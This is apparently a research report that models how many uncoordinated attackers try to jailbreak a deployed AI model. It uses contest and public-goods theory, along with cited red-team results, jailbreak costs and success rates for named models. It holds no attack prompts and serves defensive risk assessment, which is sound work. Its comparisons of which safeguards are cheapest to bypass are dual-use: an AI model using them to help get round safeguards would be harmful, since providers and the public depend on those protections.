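# Modelling a deployed AI model's safeguards against many independent, uncoordinated attackers

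## What is being modelled: one provider and many separate attackers

Several companies run AI language models that anyone can use online, and each company limits what its model will help with. A company may want its model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a pathogen more dangerous. Some users try to get past these limits. Researchers in a young branch of AI risk assessment estimate how often these users succeed, what resources they need to succeed and how much harm follows, drawing on probability theory, the economics of contests and computer security.

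In this setting, one company, the provider, faces many people who each act alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls what these people do misuse, meaning that a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. According to the paper, testers can already measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability in a protected AI model, but relating that difficulty to overall risk, as a model of this setting must, needs more research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that some companies and outside researchers have begun trying to do this by combining test results on safeguards with expert estimates of who the adversaries are, what resources they have and how much time they would spend.

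### The provider's layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything the provider puts between a harmful request and a useful answer. In refusal training, the provider trains the model itself on examples until it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check incoming messages and outgoing answers and block those that look harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut the answer off partway through. Monitoring mostly comes later, when software and staff search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. The provider can then ban accounts. It can also limit access from the outset, for example by opening its riskiest functions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

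Providers stack these layers because each one misses some harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If three layers each let through one harmful request in ten, and they failed independently, one in a thousand would get past all three. The actual rate would be higher if disguises that get past one layer also tend to get past another, which is a good reason to test the layers together, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, as well as one at a time.

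Refusal training and classifiers largely determine the chance that a single attempt works. Monitoring, bans and access limits have more effect on how many attempts an attacker gets and how long a working method stays useful. A success rate measured in a laboratory, without bans or patches, reflects only part of the defence.

### Attackers, accounts and attempts

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Attackers are a small share of such a population, but even one in a million would be more than a thousand people.

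An attacker is a person or group that decides independently whether and how to try to get past the safeguards, and n is the number of attackers. An attempt is one try at one harmful request, and N is the number of attempts at that request. A thousand people who each try once send the classifier as many messages as one person who tries a thousand times. But the provider can ban the one person after the tenth message, and the thousand people probably bring a wider range of ideas.

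Nobody outside the providers knows n, and the providers may not know it either. User counts are a poor guide even to the number of people, since one person can hold several accounts or use several devices. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's own study acknowledges this double counting. Ban counts are also a poor guide. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), roughly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The total covers violations of any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries may use the service, so most of these accounts may have had nothing to do with jailbreaking. It also includes mistaken bans (the company reversed 42,000 bans in that half-year, after 398,000 appeals) and leaves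 out attackers the company didn't notice.

Attackers also differ widely. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but warns that these are its most notable cases and are not typical. Skill matters at least as much as motive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested attacks on four leading models, some assembled at random from a pool of known techniques and others assembled by experts. Against the same safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6%) and 385 of 500 expert ones (77%) worked across a broad set of harmful requests. Using one success rate for all attackers would therefore hide large differences between them.

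### What counts as a success

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks differ greatly in severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension, sorts them by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak yields probably harmless answers that the provider blocks only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

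Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more exactly, as a way of prompting that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed harmful information. They single it out because people who lack expertise cannot check whether an answer is right, need help with nearly every step of a long process, and need specifics. Only a method that works reliably, on most questions and in detail, meets all of those needs, and it in effect turns the protected model into an unprotected one. A narrow jailbreak may be enough for an expert who is missing a single step.

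Studies set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Timm and colleagues require it to succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain, whereas Sharma and colleagues, in their main test, looked for one that got answers to all ten questions.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the subject of the request. Xander Davies, who leads attacks on models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team took about five hours to break a model on biological misuse, where its provider had concentrated its defences, and about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful topics. An estimated chance of success therefore means little unless the modeller specifies the kind of jailbreak and the domain.

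### Three quantities a model can give

Suppose that 1,000 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, and that they are independent, meaning that one attacker's result carries no information about another's. Under these assumptions, three questions have different answers.

If 1,000 independent attackers each have a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Each attacker fails with probability 0.999, so all of them fail with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, for n attackers with chance p each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

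The expected number of successes is n × p, which here is one. This is an average over many such months. About 37% of them would have no successes, another 37% exactly one, and 26% two or more.

The last is the average effort per success. If each attacker spends five hours, the group spends 5,000 hours per expected success. The general formula is c / p, where c is the effort of one attacker, so the result doesn't depend on the number of attackers. Doubling n to 2,000 raises the chance of at least one success to 86% and the expected number of successes to two, but the effort per expected success stays at 5,000 hours.

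The three measures can give opposite impressions of the same improvement. Suppose there are 10,000 attackers and the expected number of successes is ten. If the provider halves each attacker's chance, the expected number falls to five and the effort behind each success doubles, but the chance that someone succeeds falls only from above 99.99% to 99.3%. For a model with a huge number of users, the chance that someone succeeds is therefore often the least informative of the three. It matters most where one success is enough to do the damage, for instance because the successful attacker publishes the method.

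Anthropic's stated aims fit this reasoning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued in June 2026, Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Its stated strategy is to keep other jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very resource-intensive to produce, and detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.

Researchers have measured effort in dollars and in hours, but both measures are imperfect. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those two. Using that bound, they estimate that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models. At $58, almost anyone can afford to try, and somebody will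 almost certainly succeed.

Davies compares two models released six months apart: the earlier one took the team ten minutes to break, the later one more than seven hours. Part of that fortyfold difference arises because the team broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, whereas the longer time presumably included finding one. A model of many attackers has to separate the time needed to discover a method from the time needed to reuse it, because attackers who copy a method skip the time its first finder spent discovering it. These tests also measure the testers' effort, and Shah and colleagues warn that a real attacker may put in far more than the provider's own testers. They suggest compensating by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

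### Attackers who never speak can still succeed together

Uncoordinated attackers decide separately, without a common plan. Independence is a stronger condition that requires their outcomes to be statistically unrelated. Even attackers who have never communicated all send their messages to the same classifier. If that classifier has a blind spot, it affects all their attempts, so their successes will tend to be correlated.

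The effect on the example above is large. Every attacker has a 0.1% chance overall in each row of the table, and only the link between the attackers changes.

| How the 1,000 outcomes are linked | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes | Average number of successes, when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| In one month out of ten the safeguards have a weakness that gives each attacker a 1% chance; otherwise nobody can succeed | 10% | 1 | 10 |
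| Either everyone succeeds or nobody does | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

Correlation between attackers' successes doesn't change the expected number of successes. A modeller who wrongly assumes independence will still overstate the chance that at least one attacker succeeds and understate how many succeed when any do. This error may not matter much if harm is proportional to the number of successes, but it matters a lot if ten simultaneous breaches do more than ten times the harm of one because they overwhelm the people who respond.

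Attackers can also be linked because they read the same public posts and use the same tools. One attacker's success can instead make the others less likely to succeed, if it alerts the provider and leads to a fix.

There is little direct evidence on how strongly real attackers' successes are correlated. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of their random and expert attacks across ten pairings of a model with a harm domain, and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This fits the idea that weak points in the safeguards drive success whoever is attacking. The result is only suggestive, though, because both sets of attacks came from one pool of techniques and the pairings involved only two models.

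The same caution applies to repeated attempts by one person. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example where each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which isn't true if the attacker adapts each attempt to the last answer.

### One defence for every user

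A provider's safeguards are like a single design of lock fitted to a million doors. Anyone who works out how to open one door can open all of them, and can show other people how. This is why Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks counts how easily other people can obtain a technique as well as what it unlocks.

The single design also helps the defender, because the provider can study all the attacks in one place and quickly update the safeguards for every user. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly to research jailbreaks this way. When researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, one new classifier blocked it almost completely for every user.

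Stricter safeguards also affect ordinary users. That new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Fortune (2026) reported that in Anthropic's early data, from soon after the model's launch, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's own answers, so a weaker model stepped in during up to one session in twenty. When attackers are rare, wrongly blocked users can far outnumber them. With 1,000 attackers among a billion users, a stricter setting that wrongly blocks one ordinary user in a thousand blocks about a million people in order to hinder a thousand. Providers therefore cannot simply tighten the safeguards until nobody gets through, and any realistic model has to treat the strength of the defence as a trade-off between stopping attackers and serving ordinary users.

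Timm and colleagues point out that a model of one provider leaves out what attackers do elsewhere. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can look for a weaker AI model from another company, and the harm may still occur, though not through the first provider's model.

### The steps of the model

1. Choose the rule by which the attackers' separate efforts add up. The result may depend on the sum of their efforts, on the best single effort or on the weakest.
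2. Write the struggle between attackers and provider as a contest, with a formula that turns the effort on each side into a probability of winning.
3. Estimate from test data how one attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts, N.
4. Scale up from one attacker to n, allowing for differences in skill and for outcomes that go together.
5. Estimate how often someone discovers a universal jailbreak, using red teams (testers who attack a system on the provider's behalf) and bug bounties (prizes for outsiders who report a flaw).
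6. Add time: bans remove attackers, patches close jailbreaks, and sharing spreads them before the patch arrives.
7. Turn breaches into expected harm, counting only uplift, which is the harm a model adds to what people could have done without it.
8. Check the result against a real case, the public launch of Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026.

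## Choosing how the attackers' efforts add up

Suppose three attackers spend 10, 20 and 70 hours trying to get past the same safeguards. A modeller could count their effort as 100 hours (the sum), 70 (the maximum) or 10 (the minimum), and each figure suits a different kind of harm.

The choice comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit a whole group no matter who contributes. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two rules, under which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied all three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the work of all its builders, their efforts add up (total effort). If the enemy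 can climb over at the lowest point, only the least effort counts (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the greatest effort counts (best shot).

In both papers, the group is trying to produce something useful, such as a reliable system. Here the group is the attackers and the "good" they produce is a breach, so anything that weakens their effort helps the model's provider.

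| Rule | Group effort | With 10, 20 and 70 hours | If the 10-hour attacker gives up | If the 70-hour attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest-link row assumes that each attacker has taken on a part the others need, so the group gets nothing if anyone leaves. Banning the least persistent attacker has a small effect under total effort, has no effect under best shot, and leaves the group with nothing under weakest link.

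### Three kinds of harm

Total effort suits harm that people do separately. If each of the three attackers uses the model to write fraudulent emails, each adds victims, so the total damage is roughly the sum of the damage each one does.

The best-shot rule suits a universal jailbreak that its finder publishes, because a second, weaker jailbreak then adds little. Hirshleifer expected the rule to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort has a chance of securing it.

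The maximum applies to what the attackers find, but not necessarily to the hours they spend. Suppose each hour of searching has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the three attackers search independently for a total of 100 hours, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, the same as for one person searching for 100 hours. The 70-hour search alone has only a 6.8% chance. Taking the maximum of the hours would be right if everyone tried the same ideas in the same order, because the longest search would then cover everything the other two attackers tried. Real attackers read some of the same public posts, so they probably fall between these two cases.

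Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for cases between total effort and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary sum, and giving weight only to the smallest contribution gives the weakest link. A modeller can instead put the greatest weight on the largest contribution to get a rule between total effort and best shot. For example, if half of what the two less persistent attackers tried was repetition, their 30 hours count as 15, which brings the three attackers' effective search to 85 hours when added to the most persistent attacker's 70.

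The weakest-link rule suits a harmful project in which an attacker needs the model's help with every step. It applies more naturally to the steps of one project than to separate people, since uncoordinated attackers don't divide up the work. Suppose the chance of getting a useful answer is 50% for each of two steps and 10% for a third. The project can then succeed at most 10% of the time, and only 2.5% of the time if the three outcomes are independent. The hardest step sets the upper limit, and the project reaches it only if the attacker gets useful answers to the other steps whenever they get one to the hardest, which is roughly what happens with a universal jailbreak. The provider can therefore stop the whole project by blocking one indispensable step, as long as the attacker can't get help with that step from a textbook or another model.

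Modelling some harms requires two rules. Suppose three attackers attempt the same three-step project, and each gets a good answer to a different step and poor answers to the other two. All three fail, but if they post their answers, a fourth person can collect the best answer to each step and may succeed. The modeller would use best shot across people for each step, then weakest link across the steps.

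### Who works and who waits

The rules also affect how much effort people choose to make. A free rider leaves the work to others and enjoys the result. In Varian's model, each player i chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of it, and gains vᵢ if the group succeeds. The probability of success, P(X), rises with the group's effort X, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The player's expected payoff is:

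vᵢ P(X) − cᵢ xᵢ

Beyond some point, an extra hour costs a player more than it is worth. This stopping point is higher for players with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ. Suppose three attackers want the same jailbreak and have stopping points of 10, 20 and 70 hours.

Under total effort, the keenest attacker wants the group to reach 70 hours and will make up any shortfall. Hours from the other two therefore wouldn't raise the total, so they free-ride and the keenest attacker works all 70. Varian shows that, in general, the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the outcome.

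Under weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least active member, and anyone who does less lowers the result for the whole group. All three therefore make the same effort, and the player with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the maximum, here 10 hours. Any common level from zero to 10 is stable, but Varian thinks the highest is likely because every player prefers it. There is no free riding, but the group can get stuck at a low level if each member expects little from the others.

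Under best shot, one attacker works and the rest free-ride. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) shows that in contests between groups, the most motivated member may free-ride on a less motivated one, because players can't add to each other's work. If someone has already spent 50 hours, a keener attacker who wants to reach 70 needs only 20 more hours under total effort but must spend the full 70 under best shot, and the improvement may not be worth 70 hours. An early version of Varian's paper is therefore too strong in treating best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the keenest player doing the work.

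If attackers free-ride, adding more of them can have little effect. Varian finds that under total effort, a group of identical players puts in the same combined effort however many players it has. When players differ in how hard they find effort, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include somebody who finds it unusually easy, such as a very skilled attacker. Under weakest link, a larger group does worse because it is more likely to include somebody who finds effort unusually hard.

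These predictions don't apply to private misuse, even though its harms add up. One fraudster gains nothing when another gets past the safeguards, so neither has a reason to wait for the other. If the safeguards stay the same, doubling the number of similar fraudsters should roughly double the harm.

### Putting a defence on the other side

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a best-shot group of attackers against a weakest-link group of defenders. The attacking group's effort equals that of its most active member, and the defending group's effort equals that of its least active member. The attackers' chance of winning is their group's effort divided by the sum of both groups' efforts, and everyone on the winning side benefits. One example is a software system that fails if a virus infects any part of it, so a single successful virus achieves the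 goal of all the virus writers.

In every equilibrium of this contest (where nobody would gain by changing only their own effort), exactly one attacker is active and all the defenders make the same effort. If the attacker who values success most values it at 100, another who values it at just over 25 can be the only active one, provided the defenders make little effort. When Chowdhury and Topolyan let the attackers' efforts add up instead, only those who value success most are active.

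A provider differs somewhat from this group of defenders because it sets all its safeguards itself, so there are no members who could wait for one another. Whether its defence is a weakest link depends on how the safeguards are arranged. If attackers can reach the same model through several products, the worst-guarded product matters most. If every request has to pass through several layers, an attacker has to get past even the strongest one.

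### Larger groups and easier targets

Chowdhury and Topolyan assume that all the players know how much the others value winning, which is unrealistic for thousands of strangers. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, examine what happens as groups grow and players fail to coordinate. Their players are computer users defending themselves. Each can pay for protection, which may help everyone, or for self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces only that player's own loss. A player who faces an attack with probability p and could lose L has an expected loss of:

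pL(1 − s)(1 − H)

Here s is the level of self-insurance and H is the level of protection, both between 0 and 1. The five games differ in how the players' efforts determine H.

| Game | What protection depends on | Example | Result for large groups of identical players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The average effort | The speed of a file transfer shared among many computers | Protection rarely pays, because each player gets back only a small share of its benefit |
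| Weakest link | The lowest effort | One weak password that lets an intruder into an organisation | A slight doubt about one player can end all protection |
| Best shot | The highest effort | A document that stays available while one computer keeps it safe | Nobody settles into the role of protector |
| Weakest target | Whether a player makes the lowest effort; if so, the attack succeeds | Taking over the easiest machines to send spam | No fixed level of effort is stable |
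| Weakest target with mitigation | The same, except that the weakest player's own effort may stop the attack | A specific flaw with an easy fix | Everyone protects fully if protection costs no more than self-insurance |

The best-shot game is the most relevant to a search for a universal jailbreak. Identical players who decide at the same moment all start protecting the group when they see that nobody is, then all stop when they see others doing it. They would be better off with a single protector, but have no way to agree on who it should be. Players who differ can settle on one protector, for instance if one has much more to lose than the rest. Even so, Grossklags and colleagues show that if players start from random levels of effort, the chance that they settle on one protector falls towards zero as the group grows. Attackers who don't know each other would have the same trouble choosing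 one person to do the searching. A modeller should therefore not assume that a large population contains just one active attacker, even if all its members want only the jailbreak itself.

The weakest-target games describe attackers who don't care which model they use or which harmful topic they exploit. Against such attackers, a provider can reduce its own breaches by being slightly harder to attack than its competitors, but the total harm hardly changes.

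### Do attackers really free-ride?

Theory predicts that free riding should be greatest under best shot and least under weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this in experiments where players moved one after another, though they note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. A modeller should therefore expect the most free riding under best shot. But uncoordinated attackers often can't see what others are doing until somebody publishes a method, so their free riding probably consists much more of copying published jailbreaks than of deliberately waiting for someone else to find one.

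The theory also assumes that attackers want only the shared result, but many people jailbreak for other reasons. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 13.4% of respondents reported jailbreaking for entertainment, 14.2% to explore the system's capabilities and boundaries, and 13.2% to get specific information, and respondents could give more than one reason. Someone who wants information may be content with another person's jailbreak, but someone who enjoys the challenge has to do at least some of the work. Only about a third of the reasons given fit the free-riding assumption well. However, the survey covers ordinary users, and people planning serious harm may care much more about the result.

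*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models for work or leisure, found that curiosity, fun and concern about the technology motivated them. One participant mentioned an audience of about 100,000 people. Such attention goes to the person who posts a result, not to those who wait for someone else to post one. Likewise, a bounty hunter earns nothing from a rival's success, and may lose the prize if the programme pays only for the first report.

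These motives may be less common among the most dangerous attackers. Grossklags and colleagues describe a similar change in computer hacking, where the hacker communities of the 1980s and 1990s valued reputation, intellectual achievement and even entertainment above money, while later attackers increasingly sought profit. Attackers who seek profit don't always free ride either, since a criminal may want a jailbreak that nobody else has because the provider is less likely to notice it.

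A modeller can adjust Varian's payoff to include private rewards. If an hour of jailbreaking costs an attacker c in time and money but brings r in enjoyment, prestige or expected prize money, the net cost is c − r. When r is at least as large as c, the attacker has no reason to stop searching just because others are searching. Suppose 1,000 people want a universal jailbreak to exist, and r is at least as large as c for 600 of them. Even if the other 400 free-ride, 600 people still search, whereas the strict best-shot prediction is one.

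### Matching the harm to a rule

The table gives a starting point for each kind of harm. A provider worried about several kinds needs a separate calculation for each, because the same attackers can produce both a large total of minor misuses and a small chance of one very serious breach.

| Harm of concern | Rule | What to calculate | Free riding among attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate private misuses, such as fraud | Total effort | The sum of the harm each attacker does | Little, because one attacker's success doesn't help another |
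| A universal jailbreak that its finder publishes | Best shot | The best method anyone finds, counting everyone's search hours minus repetition | Likely among people who want only the method, unlikely among hobbyists and bounty hunters |
| One person's project that needs every step answered | Weakest link, across steps | The chance of getting the hardest step answered, as an upper limit | None within the project, because one person has to get all the answers |
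| A project built from several people's published answers | Best shot for each step, then weakest link across steps | The best available answer to each step, then the worst of these | Likely, because one person can collect what others found |
| Misuse by people who will accept any model or topic | Weakest target | How hard the easiest model or topic is to exploit | Little, because each attacker still needs their own answers |

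## Writing the struggle as a contest

The attackers' chance of success depends on both their total effort and the strength of the safeguards. A hundred hours of searching that might be enough to break weak safeguards may be hopeless against strong ones. Economists combine the two sides in a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into a probability of winning.

Three forms are common. In the table, x is the attacker's effort and y the defender's, both in the same units, such as dollars. The examples use m = 1 and a = 0.02.

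| Form | Attacker's chance of winning | 50 against 100 | 100 against 200 | 0 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (Tullock) | xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ) | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Difference (logit) | eᵃˣ / (eᵃˣ + eᵃʸ) | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| All-pay auction | 1 if x > y, 0 if x < y | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the ratio form, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so doubling both changes nothing. With m = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. A higher m makes the contest more decisive. At m = 2, an attacker who spends 50 against 100 wins 20% of the time instead of 33%.

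In the difference form, each side's chance of winning depends on the gap between their efforts, and a side that makes no effort still has some chance. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, considers this more realistic where a target is hard to damage even when nobody is actively defending it. It could also suit cases where ordinary users occasionally get a harmful answer without trying. Hausken quotes Hirshleifer's advice that the ratio form fits contests with full information and an undifferentiated battlefield, and the difference form fits those with refuges, imperfect information and fatigue.

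In an all-pay auction, the higher spender always wins and both sides lose what they spent. This would fit safeguards that always gave way to a known amount of computing power. The auction is the limit of the ratio form as m grows. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) notes that in a simple contest between two players, any m above 2 already gives the same payoffs as the auction.

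*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a reason to use the ratio form with m = 1 for attacks on AI systems. In its model, an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw, and each takes a random amount of time. If the attacker takes three months on average and the defender takes one, the attacker finds it first a quarter of the time. In general, the attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's rate of discovery divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the ratio form.

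### One attacker facing a known defence

The model below is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative. The provider moves first and chooses a level of defence d, at a cost of c per unit. Besides staff and software, c includes the three side effects of jailbreak defences that *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) examines: refusals of harmless requests, worse performance and extra computing.

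Each attacker then sees d and decides how much to spend, x. Success is worth v to that attacker, and θ is the amount of attack effort that matches one unit of defence. The attacker wins with probability x/(x + θd), so the expected payoff is:

v · x/(x + θd) − x

The attacker keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize. The derivative of the expected prize is vθd/(x + θd)². Setting it equal to 1 gives the attacker's best spending and the resulting chance of success:

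x = √(vθd) − θd

chance of success = 1 − √(θd/v)

Once θd reaches v, even the first dollar would return less than a dollar, so the attacker spends nothing. Majumdar and Chavan derive the same response for a single attacker. The table shows this response for v = 10,000 and θ = 1.

| Defence, d | Attacker's spending, x | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 6,400 | 1,600 | 20% |
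| 8,100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Attackers spend the same against a very weak defence of 100 as against a strong one of 8,100, because the weak one takes little effort to beat and the strong one is hardly worth attacking. A provider therefore can't judge its safeguards by the volume of attacks alone, and a rise in attacks after it tightens them may be a sign of progress.

The prize v should include only what the attacker gains over their next best option, such as one of the less protected models that Timm and colleagues tested. If an attacker can get equally good help from a competitor's model for $58, success against this provider is worth at most $58 to them, so they are easy to deter.

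### Many attackers who do separate harm

Suppose n attackers each want the model's help for a private purpose, such as fraud, and each success does harm L. The provider chooses d to minimise the cost of defence plus the expected harm:

cd + nL(1 − √(θd/v))

The best defence is d = n²L²θ/(4c²v), which leaves each attacker with this chance of success:

1 − nLθ/(2cv)

If this expression is zero or negative, the provider sets θd = v and deters everyone. The next table uses v = 10,000, L = 100 and c = θ = 1.

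| Attackers, n | Defence, d | Each attacker's chance | Expected successes | Defence cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 95% | 9.5 | 975 |
| 50 | 625 | 75% | 37.5 | 4,375 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 50% | 50 | 7,500 |
| 150 | 5,625 | 25% | 37.5 | 9,375 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 10,000 |

The number of successful attacks first rises with the number of attackers and then falls. Each new attacker adds another chance of success but also makes defence more worthwhile, because the same safeguards work against every attacker. Above 100 attackers, the stronger defence outweighs the extra attempts.

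This is mathematically the same as Majumdar and Chavan's problem for one attacker, with the loss multiplied by n. They find three possible outcomes, depending on the cost of defence: the defender adds nothing, adds some protection but still faces attacks, or deters the attacker completely. Adding nothing can be best in their model because the defender already has some protection. Here the defence starts from zero, so a small first amount is always worth adding.

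The fall in successes depends on c staying the same as n grows, which is unlikely if the attackers come with a growing user base. If the number of users doubles, the harm from wrongly blocking some of them doubles too. Suppose c consists entirely of this harm, and the provider's whole user base doubles, taking the number of attackers from 100 to 200. Then c rises from 1 to 2, each attacker's chance of success stays at 50%, and expected successes rise from 50 to 100 instead of falling to zero. In this model, the case for stricter safeguards grows with the share of users who are attackers, not with the total number of users.

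The result also requires every attacker to face the full defence. A classifier can check a million conversations as strictly as one if the provider pays for the computing, but a fixed team of human reviewers has to divide its time. If the whole defence were divided equally among the attackers, each would face d/n. With the numbers above, the provider would then spend 0.25 per attacker, and each attacker would have a 99.5% chance of success however many there were.

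Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a version of the ratio form to analyse a similar problem in cybersecurity. A defender with limited capacity to process warning signs has to protect N attack surfaces, or separate places where an attacker could get in. If the defender splits this capacity equally among ten surfaces and they share no information, each gets a tenth of it. If each surface can also use half of the information from the other nine, its effective capacity rises to 55% of the total, and full sharing raises it to 100%. Bono concludes that full sharing can cancel the attacker's advantage from having more places to attack. For an AI provider, the equivalent is using what one attacker's conversations reveal to protect against all the others.

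### One disaster, whoever causes it

Now suppose the provider loses L once if anybody succeeds, however many others do. This might describe a jailbreak that its finder publishes, or an attack so severe that a second one would add little to the damage. If the attackers are independent, all n fail with probability (θd/v)^(n/2), so the provider minimises:

cd + L[1 − (θd/v)^(n/2)]

With two or more attackers, the best choice is either no defence or enough to deter everyone, because most of the benefit comes only as the defence approaches full deterrence. Suppose there are ten attackers, the provider loses 9,000 if anyone succeeds, and v, c and θ are as before. With no defence, somebody succeeds, so the provider loses 9,000. Full deterrence costs 10,000. A defence of 5,000 is worse than either, because each attacker still has a 29% chance of succeeding, so somebody succeeds 97% of the time and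 the expected total cost is about 13,700.

Full deterrence costs cv/θ, here 10,000, so it is worthwhile when L exceeds that amount. The number of attackers doesn't affect this threshold, as long as there are at least two. For a provider worried about mass casualties, L could be far above the threshold. The harder question is then whether the provider can afford any defence that deters every attacker.

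Correlation between the attackers changes this all-or-nothing result. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that somebody succeeds equals one attacker's chance, 1 − √(θd/v). With a loss of 9,000, the best defence is then 2,025, with a 55% chance of disaster and a total cost of 6,975. Partial defence is worthwhile because a barrier that stops one attacker stops them all. Full deterrence is the best choice only when the loss reaches 20,000, twice the threshold for independent attackers.

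### A prize that the attackers share

Attackers may also work towards a common result, such as a public jailbreak that they can all use. If their efforts add up to X, they succeed with probability X/(X + θd), and success is worth v to each of them. An attacker considering one more dollar compares its cost with the same increase in probability as a lone attacker would. The total is therefore:

X = √(vθd) − θd

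Together, the attackers spend the same amount as one attacker would alone. If the defender spends 2,500, ten attackers spend an average of 250 each and a thousand spend an average of 2.50 each, and in both cases the group has a 50% chance of success. If their prizes differ, only those with the largest prize spend anything. This is the contest version of Varian's free-riding result.

Total spending does depend on n if only one person can collect the prize, as with a bounty for the first report of a flaw. Suppose attacker i wins the whole prize with probability xᵢ/(X + θd). Attackers then have no reason to wait for somebody else to succeed, because they would gain nothing from it. At a defence of 2,500, a single attacker spends 2,500 and succeeds 50% of the time, while ten attackers spend about 6,770 in total and one of them succeeds 73% of the time. As more people join, total spending approaches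 7,500 and the chance of success approaches 75%. A prize for one winner can attract much more searching than a jailbreak that everybody can use, even if both are worth the same to each person.

### When attackers are unequal, uninformed or having fun

Real attackers differ widely in how much they value success. Suppose 199 attackers would each gain 10,000 from success and one would gain a million. A defence of 10,000 deters the 199, but the other attacker spends 90,000 and has a 90% chance of success. Deterring that attacker too takes a defence of a million, so the attacker with the most to gain determines how much defence is needed to deter everyone.

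If each successful attack causes only 100 in harm, spending another 990,000 to stop the last attacker is not worthwhile. If the provider instead faces a single disaster with a loss of 500,000, it does best by spending 62,500 on defence. This deters the other 199 attackers but leaves the most motivated one with a 75% chance of success. One unusually motivated attacker is therefore enough to make a partial defence better than either extreme.

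Hausken and Bier (2011) find in *Defending against multiple different attackers* that one very strong attacker can make the others withdraw by taking so much of the asset that little is left for them. The defender then concentrates entirely on the strong attacker. This result applies to jailbreaks mainly when attackers compete for the same prize. Fraudsters usually don't, because a model that one of them has jailbroken is just as useful to the next.

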